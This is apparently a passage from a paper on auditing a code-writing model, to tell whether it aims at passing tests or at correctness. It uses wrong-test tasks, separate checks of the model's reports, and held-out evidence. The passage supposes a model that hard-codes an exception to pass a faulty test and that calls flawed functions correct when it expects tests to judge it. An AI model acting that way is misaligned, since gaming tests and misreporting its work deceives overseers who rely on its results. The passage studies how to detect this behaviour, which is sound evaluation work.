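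To learn what the model aims at, the auditor needs tasks on which passing the tests and being correct conflict. He could write 300 tasks that each include one wrong test. In one, the description gives the proper rule for leap years, but a test expects 1900 to be a leap year. The instructions say to follow the description if the two conflict, because otherwise a model that followed the test might reasonably have taken it as part of the request. A model that aims at passing would add an exception for 1900, while one that aims at correctness would follow the description and fail the test. The auditor should also give the model the same tasks with the tests corrected, to make sure it can write the functions.

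If the model adds no such exception in 300 tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would add one in fewer than 1% of similar tasks. A model that added one 1% of the time would add none in 300 tasks only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor should run some of these tasks in the exact format of the training data and some in other formats, in case the model's behavior depends on the format.

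The auditor needs to test the model's reports about its programs separately, since a model might write good programs and still misreport bad ones. The auditor could show it a function that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year, along with tests that the function passes, and ask if the function is correct. Either an evaluation simulator or an honest model that overlooked the problem could answer "yes". To tell them apart, the auditor could ask the model in a fresh conversation to find a year for which the function fails. If the model names 1900 but regularly calls such functions correct when it expects the tests to judge its answer, it probably didn't just overlook the problem.

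The auditor's report could list the hypotheses that each result leaves equivalent next to the claim that it supports.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Hypotheses still equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 programs pass the usual tests | The model passes about 90% of such tasks | It aims at correctness, or at passing |
| Engineers' labels for 150 programs | About 85% of the programs are correct | It made honest mistakes, or stopped once the tests passed |
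| No exceptions in 300 tasks with a wrong test | It rarely puts a wrong test above a clear description | It aims at correctness, or at what the engineers would approve |

Adding more tasks of the same kind can't remove the last row. The engineers approve a program they can judge exactly when it is correct, so Theorem 5.2 applies again with the engineers as the evaluator. The report should therefore name the kinds of program that the engineers couldn't judge, such as very long ones, and make no claim about the model's aim on those programs. More capable reviewers or mathematical proofs of correctness could shorten that list.

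The company should set aside the labels, the second tests and the wrong-test tasks before training begins. If it later rewards the model for doing well on them, they become part of the score. Aiming at the combined score would then explain the model's results as well as aiming at correctness would. The company should also keep a copy of the original model to compare activations against.

Evidence that never affects the reward can still lose its value if the company uses it to choose between models. Suppose a model that aims only to pass has a 5% chance of getting through the audit by luck. If the company trains 20 such models independently and audits them all, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The auditor can guard against this by keeping a separate set of tasks secret and using it once, on the model the company has already chosen.
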